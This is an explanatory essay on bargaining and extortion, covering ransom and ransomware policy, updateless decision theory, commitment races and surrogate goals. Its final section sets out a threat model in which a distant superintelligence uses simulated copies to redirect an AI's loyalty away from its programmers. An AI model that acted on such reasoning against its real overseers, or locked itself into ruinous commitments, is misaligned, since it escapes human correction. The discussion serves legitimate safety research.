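Suppose one player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects. If she rejects, both get nothing. If she accepts anything, she will get very small offers. Rejecting everything below $5 gives the proposer a reason to offer $5, but leaves her with nothing when he offers less. An intermediate rule is to accept an unfair offer just often enough that the proposer earns slightly less on average than he would from a fair one. If he wants to keep $9, she accepts slightly less than 5 times in 9, so he averages slightly under $9 × 5/9 = $5. If he wants to keep $6, she accepts slightly less than 5 times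 in 6.

The proposer still does best by offering half, and the responder still gets something from proposers who don't. The Copenhagen bargainers were much harsher than they needed to be. They wrecked 70 percent of bargains, when slightly more than 37.5 percent would have made a demand for 80 points unprofitable.

The rule also applies to threats if we take a threatener's fair gain to be zero. In the extortion game, the victim can then pay slightly less than one time in 11. This barely helps her, because when an extorter threatens her by mistake, she still loses about 92 on average instead of 100.

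Refusing only some of the time helps much more when the threat is expensive to carry out. The blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail risks $1,000,000 to gain $1,000. If her victim pays 99.8 percent of the time, she loses about $1,000 per letter on average, so she sends none if she knows this. A victim who receives a letter by mistake then loses about $3,000 on average, while one who always refuses loses $1,000,000.

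The saving depends on the blackmailer being able to distinguish a victim who pays 99.8 percent of the time from one who always pays. Few blackmailers could do that, and few victims could persuade anyone that they followed such a rule. The victim's choice must also be unpredictable, because a blackmailer who could foresee the dice roll would send letters only when the victim was going to pay. The victim also has to know roughly what the blackmailer stands to gain and lose. Without that knowledge, refusing every time is safer.

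Another difficulty is that the rule assumes both sides agree on what is fair. Suppose two people each believe they deserve $6 of the $10. One offers $4 and keeps $6. The other thinks the proposer deserves only $4, so she accepts slightly less than 4 times in 6. They lose just over a third of their bargains even though neither is trying to exploit the other, and the rule gives them no way to find out who is right. If people revise their idea of fairness after many rejections, a stubborn partner can get them to accept less, but if they never revise it, the losses continue.

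With a pure threat, there is nothing to divide, and both sides could agree that the fair price for not burning down a shop is zero. But they can still disagree about whether a demand is a threat at all. Someone who thinks he is asking for his rightful share will not be deterred by a rule meant to make extortion unprofitable, because he does not think he is extorting anyone.

### Whether refusing ransoms deters kidnappers

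Kidnappings offer some evidence of how real extorters respond to policies on concessions, because governments have followed different policies for decades and kidnappers can often tell which country a hostage comes from. In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) compared three groups of countries that differed in how often they made concessions. They estimated that terrorists' successful negotiations encouraged 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26 to 57 percent more over the longer period from 1978 to 2013.

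The period after the attacks of September 11, 2001, is more useful for judging refusal policies, because the United States and Britain kept to theirs more closely then. *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (Horner, 2016) reports that the researchers identified eight countries, mostly in Europe, known to make concessions. Sandler summed up the result as trading one hostage for another, since each hostage a country recovered by making concessions led to roughly one more kidnapping.

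These estimates suggest that refusal deters some kidnappers, but far fewer than in the illustration above, where 2 percent of extorters were indiscriminate and a payer faced about 14 times as many threats as a refuser. Taken at face value, the highest estimate for kidnapping implies that a country that concedes faces less than twice as many kidnappings as it would if it refused. A country that cared only about its own hostages would therefore do better by refusing only if each refusal harmed it less than about twice as much as each concession. That is unlikely when refusing may lead to the hostage's death.

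The calculation leaves out what kidnappers do with the money. Sandler argues that ransoms give terrorists the resources they need as well as a reason to take more hostages. This strengthens the case for refusing, but it also makes the figures harder to read as evidence of deterrence. Kidnappings might increase after a payment because the group can afford more of them, even if it never considers which governments pay.

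The United States is the most awkward case for deterrence because it had more victims than any other country, 84 since 2001, despite its policy of not paying ransoms. Horner quotes Sandler's reply that terrorists take Americans for publicity, and that the number would have been much higher if Washington had paid. This is plausible, but it means that many kidnappers of Americans behave like the extorters in the game who threaten whether or not the target will pay. *Four Myths About Ransoms*, an opinion article from 2015, uses a similar argument to support paying. In most terrorist kidnappings, the first demands are political, such as the release of prisoners, and kidnappers usually ask for money only later, as a second choice. ISIS made no ransom demand for its 17 hostages in Syria until at least November 2013, many months after capturing them.

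Brandt and colleagues could not assign policies to countries at random, so other factors may explain part of the difference, such as how many of a country's citizens work in dangerous places and which groups regard it as an enemy. The security news site HSToday describes a similar problem in Latin America, where kidnappings declined after governments destroyed the groups responsible, often by brutal repression, but officials took the decline as proof that refusing concessions worked.

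Another statistical study gives mixed support. The economist Otto Reich and his co-authors estimated that a 10 percent increase in the rate at which governments negotiate goes with an increase of about 7 percent in terrorist activity (an elasticity of around 0.7). They found no clear pattern in monthly data for individual countries.

The harm from refusing is easier to see. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* describes how France moved towards refusing concessions in 2010, after a failed attempt to rescue an aid worker in Niger. Of the 16 French hostage deaths in New America's database, 12 came after that attempt. Refusal can also harm other countries' hostages, because governments that will not pay are more likely to try a rescue. In 2014, an American raid in Yemen led to the death of Pierre Korkie, a South African whose captors had received $200,000 and were due to release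 him within hours.

### Bans on paying for ransomware

Ransomware is software that locks or steals a victim's data until the victim pays. Because the criminals who use it mostly want money, they should be easier to deter than political kidnappers. Debabrata Dey, who studied ransomware incentives in an economic model, said in the University of Kansas' *Corporate victims of ransomware may make matters worse by paying attackers* that a victim who pays encourages hackers to come back for everyone else as well. A firm whose systems are down has little reason to consider the effect on others, so some governments want to decide for it whether to pay.

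A legal ban on ransom payments can serve as a precommitment because legislators pass it before the attack, attackers can read it, and a hospital manager cannot repeal it during a crisis. North Carolina and Florida have banned such payments by public bodies. A North Carolina official quoted in The Record's *An inside look into states efforts to ban govt ransomware payments* said the law takes the decision about paying "off the table". A bill passed by Pennsylvania's senate would be less binding because, according to StateScoop, it would allow payments after the governor's office declared a disaster emergency. That exception would reward an attacker for causing an emergency.

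In December 2026, the British government announced a broader ban on ransomware payments. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* says that hospitals, schools, councils and providers of critical infrastructure will no longer be allowed to pay, and that medium and large businesses will have to report attacks. The measures are to be included in the National Security Bill. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* notes that the government gave no timetable and did not explain how it would enforce the ban.

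The Home Office's *Ransomware consultation options assessment* (2025) predicts that attacks will eventually decrease once criminals can no longer make money from them, but it offers little evidence for this. It counts the costs of the proposed ban but puts no money value on a fall in attacks, so the ban appears as a net loss of £2.1 million over ten years. The Home Office also admits that victims report too few attacks to provide a true baseline for measuring success.

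The number of reported attacks varies widely from quarter to quarter even without a ban. British organisations reported 173 ransomware incidents to the data protection regulator in the first quarter of 2023, 511 in the second and 211 in the third. A ban starting that July would have appeared to cut attacks by more than half.

The Home Office cites industry research from 2023 in which an attack cost victims who paid $5.06 million on average, not counting the ransom, and victims who refused $5.17 million. The firms that refuse are not a random sample, though. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox*, a Tinbergen Institute working paper, found that victims with fully recoverable backups were much less likely to pay. A firm with no backups could lose far more by refusing than the averages suggest. If refusing did cost every victim so little, even the act rule would favour it, and victims would need no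 special rule. The same paper found no evidence that attackers commonly return to extort a victim again, which weakens one of the usual selfish reasons for not paying.

A ban on ransom payments protects hospitals only if attackers avoid them because they cannot pay. Past attacks give reason to doubt that they will. Government policy already prevented central funds from being used for ransoms by January 2025, and the Home Office lists several attacks on public bodies, including the British Library in 2023 and a Scottish health board in 2024. Some of the attackers may not have known about the policy, and a well-publicised law would be easier to notice, but others may attack whatever they can get into.

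The Home Office relies on this second possibility when it rates as low the risk that a ban would shift attacks onto businesses that can still pay. Its reason is that ransomware attacks are opportunistic. But if the Home Office is right, attackers do not choose victims by whether they can pay, and the ban will do little to protect the organisations it covers. If attackers do choose that way, the ban will protect these organisations partly by sending attackers elsewhere. James Neilson of the security company OPSWAT, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, expects gangs to turn to organisations outside the ban.

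Opportunistic attackers respond to how often their victims pay on average, and a narrow ban barely changes this. The Home Office's rough estimates imply that its ban would cover about 39,000 organisations, or 1.5 percent of the British total. It uses estimates that 11 to 33 percent of victims pay, so the crime evidently survives even though most victims refuse, as threats can in the extortion game. Jen Ellis, a co-chair of the Ransomware Task Force, likewise considers bans by individual American states unlikely to have a big impact on the problem, according to Government Technology's *Banning Ransomware Payments Brings New Challenges*.

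A complete national ban would lower the average more, but it would also apply to firms that might not survive refusing to pay. The Home Office found limited industry support for such a ban, and most people it consulted there thought victims should be able to pay as a last resort. An attacker who knows that victims can pay as a last resort can try to force them into that position, as with Pennsylvania's emergencies.

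Britain's new reporting duty should eventually provide better data on attacks. But if it begins at the same time as the ban, reported attacks could rise even as actual attacks fall. For the first few years, nobody could tell whether the ban had deterred anyone.

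## How much to think before committing

A legislature can study ransomware for years before deciding whether to ban payments, and the study gives attackers no leverage over it. Deliberation may be riskier for an agent whose opponents can predict it. The agent has to work out which policy is best, and what it learns about its opponents in the process may change what it is willing to do.

The proof that information cannot hurt the best policy doesn't address how much an agent should think before committing to one. Martín Soto pressed this point in the 2024 essay that drew Yudkowsky's comment. His objection is the most serious one to the claim that updateless choice makes ignorance unnecessary, because he raises it while accepting the updateless rule.

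### Thinking as a way of learning

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but that one has not yet worked out. For example, anyone who knows the definition of pi could in principle work out whether its trillionth digit is even or odd, but without a computer she can only guess.

Soto replaces the coin in the counterfactual mugging with this digit of pi. An even digit counts as heads, and the predictor asks for $100. An odd digit counts as tails, and the predictor pays $1,000 if the agent would have paid on heads. The agent can name a random position in pi before it hears about the game, to show that the predictor did not choose a digit to its own advantage. An agent that cannot calculate the digit gives even and odd a probability of one half each, so paying is the better policy, as it was with the coin.

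The agent can find out the digit just by thinking, unlike the result of a hidden coin toss. If it calculates the digit, finds that it is even and then chooses by its new beliefs, it will refuse to pay. Before calculating, it can foresee this and that it would lose the $1,000 if the digit were odd, so it has a reason not to calculate. It also has reasons to calculate, since mathematical knowledge is useful in many situations that it cannot list in advance.

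A fully updateless agent would calculate the digit and pay anyway, because it chooses by the prior it held beforehand. But it is unclear which prior that should be. Hardly anyone would hand over $100 because pi might have begun with a 2. An agent has to treat some mathematical facts, such as pi's first digit, as settled and others, such as its trillionth, as open, and the updateless rule does not determine where to draw the line.

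The difficulty would disappear if the agent knew enough about its future, but agents rarely do. If it knew exactly when it would need the digit, it could plan around that. Soto imagines that the digit's only use is to answer a question on a television quiz, so the agent could commit to calculating it for the quiz and forgetting it straight afterwards. Or, if the agent knew that this mugging was the only game of its kind it would ever face, it could commit to paying and use the digit freely for everything else.

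Reasoning about an opponent raises the same problem. Soto points out that guessing what another agent will do is a very rough simulation of it, and that even elementary game theory gives some evidence about its choice. A victim choosing a policy towards extorters may realise partway through that some of them have probably committed to making threats whatever she does. Paying may then look like her best policy, even if refusing looked best before she realised this.

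### Commitment races

An agent that expects further thought to weaken its position has a reason to commit immediately. When several agents reason this way, they enter a commitment race, in which each gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to (Kokotajlo, 2019, *The "Commitment Races" problem*).

Kokotajlo describes agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their acts and do not care how their options came about. He calls them both bullies and cowards, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and will give in to any credible threat unless they have enough of a reputation to protect. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do.

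Which agent commits "first" depends on how much each has learned about the other by the time it chooses, not on clock time. An agent that commits on Tuesday without having thought about its opponent commits first in this sense, even if the opponent committed on Monday after working out what would happen on Tuesday.

The game of Chicken shows how the race can end. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can drive straight or yield.

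| | The other yields | The other drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| Drive straight | 10 | −50 |
| Yield | 0 | 0 |

An agent that waits to see what the other does gets 0, because an opponent that expects this will drive straight. It can instead commit early, for example by throwing its steering wheel out of the window. If it is 90 percent sure the other will yield, it expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 from committing, which is better than 0, so it commits. If the opponent starts with the same belief, it commits for the same reason, and they crash and lose 50 each.

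Both agents did the arithmetic correctly. Committing is better than waiting whenever the chance that the other will yield is above 5/6, and each agent believed it was. With a little more thought, they might have realized that an opponent in the same position would probably reason the same way. But each had a reason not to think about this, because an agent that concludes its opponent has already committed will yield.

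Experience could correct the drivers' optimism. If a share c of drivers commit early, the average payoff from committing is 10 − 60c, so it is worth doing only while c is below one in six. If drivers knew the true share, it should settle at about one in six, and one meeting in 36 would end in a crash. Learning a statistic about drivers in general also seems fairly safe, because no single opponent can change it to influence you. Powerful AIs may not have this kind of experience to learn from, because there might be only a few of them and the first bad clash could be the one that matters.

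The extortion game can turn into a race too. Suppose every victim refuses to pay extorters who can be deterred. Some victims are selective, as an updateless agent is, and will pay an extorter that has bound itself to threaten everyone without examining anyone. No single victim's policy could have prevented that commitment, so a selective victim sees nothing to gain by refusing. The other victims are stubborn and never pay. An extorter that commits early gains 10 from each selective victim and loses 1 on each stubborn one, so it profits if more than one victim in 11 is selective. Stubborn victims therefore discourage extorters from committing, but each loses 100 if an extorter commits anyway, while a selective victim loses only 10.

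In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think for a while about game theory and then rewrite themselves to resist bullying and punish it heavily. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and are locked into all-out war.

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are two standard definitions of a fair bargain. The Nash solution is the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 units of a resource, and the first can use all 100 but the second can use only 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first 66⅔ and the second 33⅓, which is two-thirds of the maximum for each. If the first AI holds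 to Kalai-Smorodinsky and the second to Nash, each asks for what it sincerely considers fair and sees the other as a bully.

People seldom end up in this position, but *The Commitment Races problem* gives several reasons why AIs might do so more often. An AI may be able to bind itself just by altering its code, and to prove to others that it has done so. Some AIs may also be hard to retaliate against. Kokotajlo describes a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. He asks how badly this would have gone if she had been able to commit to it. He once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad he had no way to bind himself.

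Becoming updateless is, in his words, "like making a bunch of commitments all at once". Updatelessness was supposed to make thinking safe, but adopting it is therefore also a way of entering the race, and an agent gains more by adopting it early. He is not certain that this will be a big problem. One objection is that an AI foolish enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would also fall for many other silly arguments, and so be unable to hurt anyone. He hopes this is right but would not count on it.

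### What Soto and Yudkowsky have each shown

Soto conceded to Yudkowsky that an updateless agent may learn anything it likes. He said he had called such agents scared of information, perhaps unfairly, to explain the subject to beginners.

The more an agent lets its actions depend on what it learns, the better it can respond to the situation it turns out to be in, but the more easily an opponent can steer it. Soto argues that any rule for making this trade-off must rely on the agent's beliefs, so agents with different priors may clash.

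The agent that committed itself in Chicken can still study its opponent as closely as it likes. Even if it learns that the other car has no steering wheel either, it will drive straight, because it chose a policy that doesn't depend on this fact. This chosen insensitivity to something the agent knows has the same effect on the decision as ignorance would.

Insensitivity does much less harm than real ignorance. The doomed driver can still call an ambulance before the crash, whereas Yudkowsky's behaviorist AI could not use what it did not know for any purpose. Yudkowsky is therefore right that an agent with a settled policy has little reason to avoid learning facts. But this does not help the agent choose a good policy. Soto has shown that this choice rests on early beliefs, formed when the agent probably knows least.

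Soto argues that if an agent learns everything first and then decides which parts to use, the procedure making that decision will have seen all the information, so an opponent that can predict the procedure can still exploit it. If the agent fixes the procedure beforehand, it is choosing by its prior again. Demski has described two updateless agents in one room as being in "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

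Soto has not shown that early beliefs will usually be bad enough to cause disasters. An AI might start with a prior that most thinking about other agents is safe, and if its opponents do too, they may all keep thinking until they find a way to cooperate. He considers it less than 50 percent likely that most superintelligences will end up with the same high degree of updatelessness and coordinate easily, but this is a personal estimate that nobody has the data to test.

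### Would capable agents race?

Yudkowsky suspects that capable agents would find something better to do than enter commitment races. He says he started working on decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational minds who knew each other well would have to betray each other in a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by betraying the other, but both would rather cooperate than both betray. He recommends the same suspicion about commitment races, which he thinks occur only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent's commitment.

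His own response is the rule for unfair offers, under which a player accepts a greedy split just rarely enough to make greed unprofitable. The rule doesn't depend on who committed first, so nobody gains by hurrying to commit. In Chicken, suppose an agent thinks the fair arrangement is to toss a coin for who yields, which is worth 5 to each driver. If its opponent has instead committed to driving straight, the agent also drives straight slightly more than one time in 12. The opponent then averages slightly less than 10 − 60/12 = 5, so it would have done better to accept the coin toss. The agent loses about 4 on average when it meets an opponent that commits anyway, but two agents that follow the rule toss the coin and never crash.

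Soto answers that an opponent can use the same method against the rule itself. It could punish you more the further your idea of fairness is from its own, so that you would do best to adopt its idea. Yudkowsky says that he would not give way to someone who played like this, and that sufficiently smart agents would not give each other any incentive to try. Soto agrees that an agent could behave this way, but sees no reason to expect most to. Refusing to give way also harms the agent that refuses, and an AI that believes most others will adapt to it has a reason to be stubborn.

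Dai is less confident than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists even in theory. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general rule. Yudkowsky agreed that he could not resolve a structural problem, and said he had only been describing what a solution would need to look like. His position therefore supports looking further for a solution but does not yet remove the worry.

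A commenter under Soto's essay argues that the races happen because racers wrongly treat accurate knowledge of their opponents as dangerous. Learning that the other driver has committed to going straight does not force you to yield. If you first try to agree on a joint plan, and drive straight often enough against anyone who has refused to coordinate, opponents have a reason to coordinate with you, and you can study them as much as you like. Soto replies that only a completely updateless agent is immune to information in this way, and such an agent is stuck with the errors in its prior. The strategy also requires both sides to have compatible ideas of a good joint plan, which the two AIs with different bargaining solutions lacked.

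Another commenter, under Kokotajlo's post, suggests wearing a blindfold. A commitment can influence only an opponent who finds out about it, so if both drivers are known to be blindfolded, neither has any reason to throw out the steering wheel. The Copenhagen players who declined to see the other side's demand used deliberate ignorance in the same way. Kokotajlo objects that putting on a blindfold is a sort of commitment, because the driver has to act on her prior from then on. Two drivers who each put one on, hoping the other will see it and yield, can still crash.

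Kokotajlo has also proposed that an AI could keep thinking about cooperation in general, but put off thinking in detail about what hostile agents are likely to do until it has found and adopted a bargaining policy with good properties. Ignorance would protect the AI until it had adopted the policy, which would protect it from then on. This seems more practical than Yudkowsky's proposal to keep an AI from ever modelling such agents, because the AI has to stay ignorant only until it has chosen a policy. The weakness, as Soto remarks, is that even basic game theory reveals something about opponents, so the AI might learn too much from the thinking it does allow itself.

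In April 2025, a forum contributor argued that a superintelligence could easily solve commitment races as a technical problem. He saw no real time pressure. An agent has to commit before it looks at the others' commitments, but it can think about its own for as long as it likes, provided the others can still predict the result. It can also choose a moderate commitment. Suppose two agents are dividing a pie, and each commits to take 51 percent without looking at the other's choice. Each also commits to destroy anything the other gets above 49 percent, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. They each end up with 47 percent, so a small overlap in their claims leads to only a small loss.

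Larger overlaps are much worse under this scheme. If both agents demand d percent, each gets 200 − 3d percent. Demands of 60 percent leave them with 20 percent each, and demands of two-thirds leave them with nothing. The scheme therefore depends on the two agents guessing each other's commitments closely, and the contributor assumed that superintelligences would. Within days he reported a potentially fatal flaw in his wider argument, which assumed that an agent could choose its commitment without accidentally imagining its opponent accurately enough for the opponent to influence it. He still thought the scheme might keep small overlaps from turning into disasters.

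### Commitments with a delay before they bind

The crash in Chicken happens because neither driver can undo a commitment after learning of the other's. One proposal would let them do so by sending all commitments through a shared system that records when each agent made them and makes them binding only after a fixed period. During that period, each agent would submit a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment. The agent that committed later could make its decision depend on the earlier agent's, but the earlier agent could not normally do the reverse.

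For example, one second after the start, Alice commits to driving straight. Bob does the same a second later, before seeing what she did. Normally they would then be certain to crash. Under the proposal, Bob submits the decision "withdraw my commitment if Alice keeps hers". Alice keeps hers, so Bob yields. With the payoffs above, he gets 0 instead of losing 50, and she gets 10. The decisions have to stay sealed, because otherwise the drivers would start a new race to announce that they won't withdraw.

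Committing first would still be an advantage, so the agents would keep racing. But the loser would have time to notice and back out, and the delay would also help agents spot commitments that conflict in less obvious ways than two cars on one road. The scheme's designer thinks the hardest part would be getting everyone to use it, since an agent that wanted to be ruthless could make its commitments elsewhere. Bob might also keep his commitment in the hope that Alice would give in. The scheme would not help against acausal extortion, because agents that cannot communicate have no shared system in which to register commitments.

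### Revising the prior

An agent that commits too early may later discover a possibility it had never thought of. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) addresses what an updateless agent should do then. A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had at the start if it had been aware of the new possibility, and follows the policy that is best by that prior.

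Their example is another game of Chicken. Alice faces a driver who predicts her policy perfectly and then makes the best reply to it. She loses 10 in a crash, 1 if she yields to a driver who goes straight, and nothing if the other driver yields. Driving straight whatever happens seems to be her best policy, since the predictor will foresee this and yield. Then she sees the predictor driving straight at her. It occurs to her for the first time that the predictor might be "crazy", meaning that it drives straight no matter what she does.

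If Alice is closed-minded, she carries on and crashes, but if she is open-minded, she asks how likely she should have considered crazy predictors at the outset. Call this probability c. Always driving straight has an expected loss of 10c, and yielding to a driver who goes straight has an expected loss of 1, so she yields if c is above one in ten. She only corrects the prior she used to choose her policy. Unlike in ordinary updating, she does not count the sight of the oncoming car as evidence that the driver is crazy.

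Open-mindedness gives other agents a new way to exploit her. A normal predictor that knows how she thinks can drive straight to make her think of crazy predictors and yield. The same could happen in the extortion game, where the stakes are ten times as high. A victim who has never considered extorters that threaten everyone will refuse to pay. If an extorter gets her to think of them, and she decides that she should have given them a probability above 10 percent, she will pay, even though the extorter has not shown that it is one of them.

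Alice could avoid this by refusing to revise her policy whenever doing so would leave her open to exploitation, but she would then crash into the predictors that really are crazy. Macé and colleagues show that, in general, an agent whose awareness can grow cannot both follow the policy that is best by its revised prior and be immune to exploitation. They prefer following the best policy and accept the risk of exploitation. They also concede that an open-minded agent might sometimes want to become closed-minded, for example if other agents find a closed-minded policy easier to predict and therefore respect it more.

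Demski's *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* argues that an agent that never revises its prior may never really learn. He imagines a predictor that returns every week to ask for another $100, always because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, the predictor would have given the agent $10,000 for each week in which it predicted the agent would have paid the $100. By the original prior, the bargain is as good in the hundredth week as in the first, so a fully updateless agent keeps paying forever. Demski expects many readers to feel that at some point they are wasting money on a world that never existed, especially if the predictor uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

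He adds an example in which the agent's prior gave a probability of one half to being born in "Lizard World" instead of on Earth. The lizards there richly reward anyone whose policy is to ignore updateless reasoning everywhere else. An updateless agent with this prior will turn down counterfactual muggings on Earth to qualify for the lizards' reward, and no amount of evidence that it lives on Earth will change this. Most people would give Lizard World almost no probability, but an agent needs a broad prior to be able to learn about the world, and such a prior includes many odd possibilities like this one.

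A commenter replied that ordinary agents have a similar problem, since someone might avoid apples all her life in the belief that God will reward her for it after death. Demski thinks the problem is worse for updateless agents, because evidence can persuade that person that her belief is false, whereas an updateless agent gives the lizards the same weight whatever it sees.

One of his suggestions is to treat the possible worlds as parties to a bargain instead of simply adding up their payoffs. Suppose the predictor comes five times and the agent starts with $500. The agent chooses how often to pay so that its final wealth in the two worlds, multiplied together, is as large as possible:

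| Times the agent pays | Final wealth if the coin favours it | Final wealth if it does not | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then stops, so it gets part of the benefit of updatelessness without ruining itself for a world that turned out not to exist. Demski calls the calculation a toy and has not worked out the theory behind it.

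Soto doubts that any of this removes the trade-off. He sees open-minded updatelessness as a search for partial commitments that look good by our present beliefs, so an agent must still decide, piece by piece, what to learn from and what to ignore. A critic in the comments under *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* makes the same point about Demski's answer. Someone with five cakes can eat some and keep the others, but cannot do both with any one cake. The objection is correct but weaker than it sounds, because Demski claims only that a person who eats two cakes and keeps three is better off than one who believes she has to eat them all or starve.

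### Making the clash less harmful

If agents cannot be sure of avoiding incompatible commitments, they might agree beforehand to limit the damage. In an April 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group working to prevent conflict between powerful AIs, recommends more work on "safe Pareto improvements". These are changes to the way agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. The approach is attractive in cases like the one with two AIs that use different bargaining solutions, because the agents do not have to agree on what is fair.

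The agenda describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource. Because each needs time to check what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out. Each AI could guard against this by adding that it will back down if the other has made an incompatible demand. That exception gives the other a reason to demand more, so each may prefer to leave it out.

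A "renegotiation program" avoids this problem by leaving the agent's demands unchanged. It acts as the agent would have acted without it, but if this leads to conflict, it proposes a less harmful outcome and accepts if the other side has proposed the same one. In Chicken, both drivers might agree that if they are about to crash, they will brake and bump gently. The two overconfident drivers would still commit and collide, but each would lose 5 instead of 50.

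This works only if the agreement doesn't make them more reckless. When a collision means a loss of 50, committing is worthwhile only if a driver is more than 83 percent sure that the other will yield. When the loss is 5, being 34 percent sure is enough. The Center on Long-Term Risk recognises this danger and expects agents to take part only if doing so does not encourage the other side to raise its demands. How agents could check this is still an open question.

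*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) studies agents that choose programs able to read each other's code. Under certain assumptions about the agents' beliefs, each agent prefers to be willing to renegotiate, at least far enough that no agent ends up worse off than if it had given in completely. In Chicken, that would raise each agent's payoff from a clash from −50 to at least 0. The paper also proves that this guarantee is the best available without stronger assumptions.

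Another kind of safe Pareto improvement deals with threats. An agent adopts a "surrogate goal", something fairly harmless that it comes to care about as much as the things an extorter would normally attack. If it gives in to threats against the surrogate exactly as often as it would have to threats against the original targets, the extorter has no reason to demand more or less than before. But if the agent refuses and the extorter carries out the threat, it does little real damage. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term a year later. Yudkowsky independently arrived at a similar idea, an AI that dreads a meaningless string of characters.

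Surrogate goals don't deter extorters, so they would complement a refusal policy but could not replace one. They would help most when an extorter threatens a refuser by mistake or without regard to her policy.

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use such methods by default, but worries that AIs or their developers could rule them out by accident. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. It may also matter whether an AI adopts a surrogate goal before or after it fixes its demands. If it adopts the goal first, it still has something to lose from threats when it makes its demands, so it has a reason to keep them modest. If it fixes its demands first, knowing that threats will be directed at the surrogate goal instead of its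 original goals, it has less reason for restraint, and its opponents have less reason to accept the surrogate.

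## Harms that no rule of choice prevents

Refusal policies, updateless choice and surrogate goals all deal with threats. But thinking about a dangerous mind can do harm even when nobody makes a threat. One way to find such harms is to suppose that everyone knows the agent will never give in. A well-informed extorter would then leave the agent alone, but someone who wanted to mislead it would have as much reason to try as before.

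### How simulated copies could mislead an AI

An AI might try to do what its programmers really want by working out who probably typed its instructions and satisfying that person's wishes. Its goal would then refer to the causes of what it observes, so anyone who could change its beliefs about those causes could change whom it serves.

Arbital describes how a distant superintelligence could do this without sending any signal:

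1. The AI thinks about which superintelligences might exist elsewhere and what they would want.
2. It concludes that one of them would gain by running a huge number of copies of AIs like itself, all with the same observations.
3. It cannot tell by examining itself whether it is one of these copies.
4. Because the copies would far outnumber the original, it decides that it is probably a copy. If it expects 999,999 copies and thinks it could equally well be any of the million AIs, it gives itself one chance in a million of being on Earth.
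5. Its best guess about who sent its instructions changes too. Its "programmers" are now whatever the superintelligence has put at the other end of the keyboard.
6. It goes on loyally serving its programmers, as it understands them. The real AI on Earth reasons in the same way as the copies, so it now serves the superintelligence.

The superintelligence would spend some computing power and might gain control of everything Earth's AI would have controlled. It would gain even more by never running the copies, as long as the AI still expected them. But if the AI could detect this bluff, the superintelligence would have a reason to run them, and simulating an early AI would take little of its computing power.

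Yudkowsky expects the manipulation to work by default if three conditions hold:

- The AI reasons about what causes its observations, using a method that treats the AI as part of the world it is reasoning about.
- It believes that distant superintelligences probably care what happens in our part of the universe, and that they probably use a decision theory that takes account of how others predict their choices.
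- Its goals depend on its beliefs about its surroundings in a way that lets someone redirect the goals by changing the beliefs.

Designers could try to remove any of these conditions. The first is hard to remove because a capable AI needs to reason about causes. Keeping the AI from modelling distant superintelligences would remove the second. To weaken the third, Arbital suggests a check that depends on something the AI senses directly, such as a switch that its programmers can press. A distant superintelligence might change what the AI believes about the switch, but it cannot stop the signal from arriving.

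In the comments on Arbital, Christiano distinguished a mild form of the problem from a severe one. In the mild form, the AI makes a few mistakes because it believes it is in a simulation, and people correct each one. This could still be serious, because every part of the AI that makes predictions could go wrong at the same time and stay wrong until someone intervened. In the severe form, the AI is 99.999 percent sure that it is in a simulation and could make tens of thousands of mistakes. Christiano regarded the severe form as a failure to learn, because an AI that has wrongly predicted a hundred times that the simulation would reveal itself ought to conclude that it isn't in one.

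If the AI expected simulators to interfere visibly at half of their opportunities, 17 uneventful opportunities would lower its odds of being simulated from 99,999 to 1 to below even. But simulators could prevent it from learning this way. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, quotes Wei Dai's point that they could stop each copy after interfering with it and start a new one from the untouched present. Plenty of copies would then always have an uneventful past, so having one would not be evidence that the AI was real.

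The reply to Christiano on Arbital raised a more basic difficulty. If the superintelligence really does run a million copies, an AI that thinks it is probably a copy may not be mistaken. A safeguard that removes only false beliefs would not remove this belief.

### When there is nothing to refuse

A refusal policy does not help here because nobody has demanded anything, and the AI believes it is doing its job. It is like a clerk who would never pay a blackmailer but follows instructions in a letter forged in her employer's name.

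(Simulators could also use copies to make a threat, by punishing any copy that did something they disliked. A refusal policy would apply to that.)

An updateless agent might do better, because it chooses one policy for all its copies and judges that policy by the prior. Suppose the real AI's choices decide a future worth a billion units, and each of a million simulated copies can gain at most 10 units by pleasing its simulators. Pleasing the simulators is then worth at most 10 million units in total, so the agent serves the real programmers even though it is almost certainly a copy.

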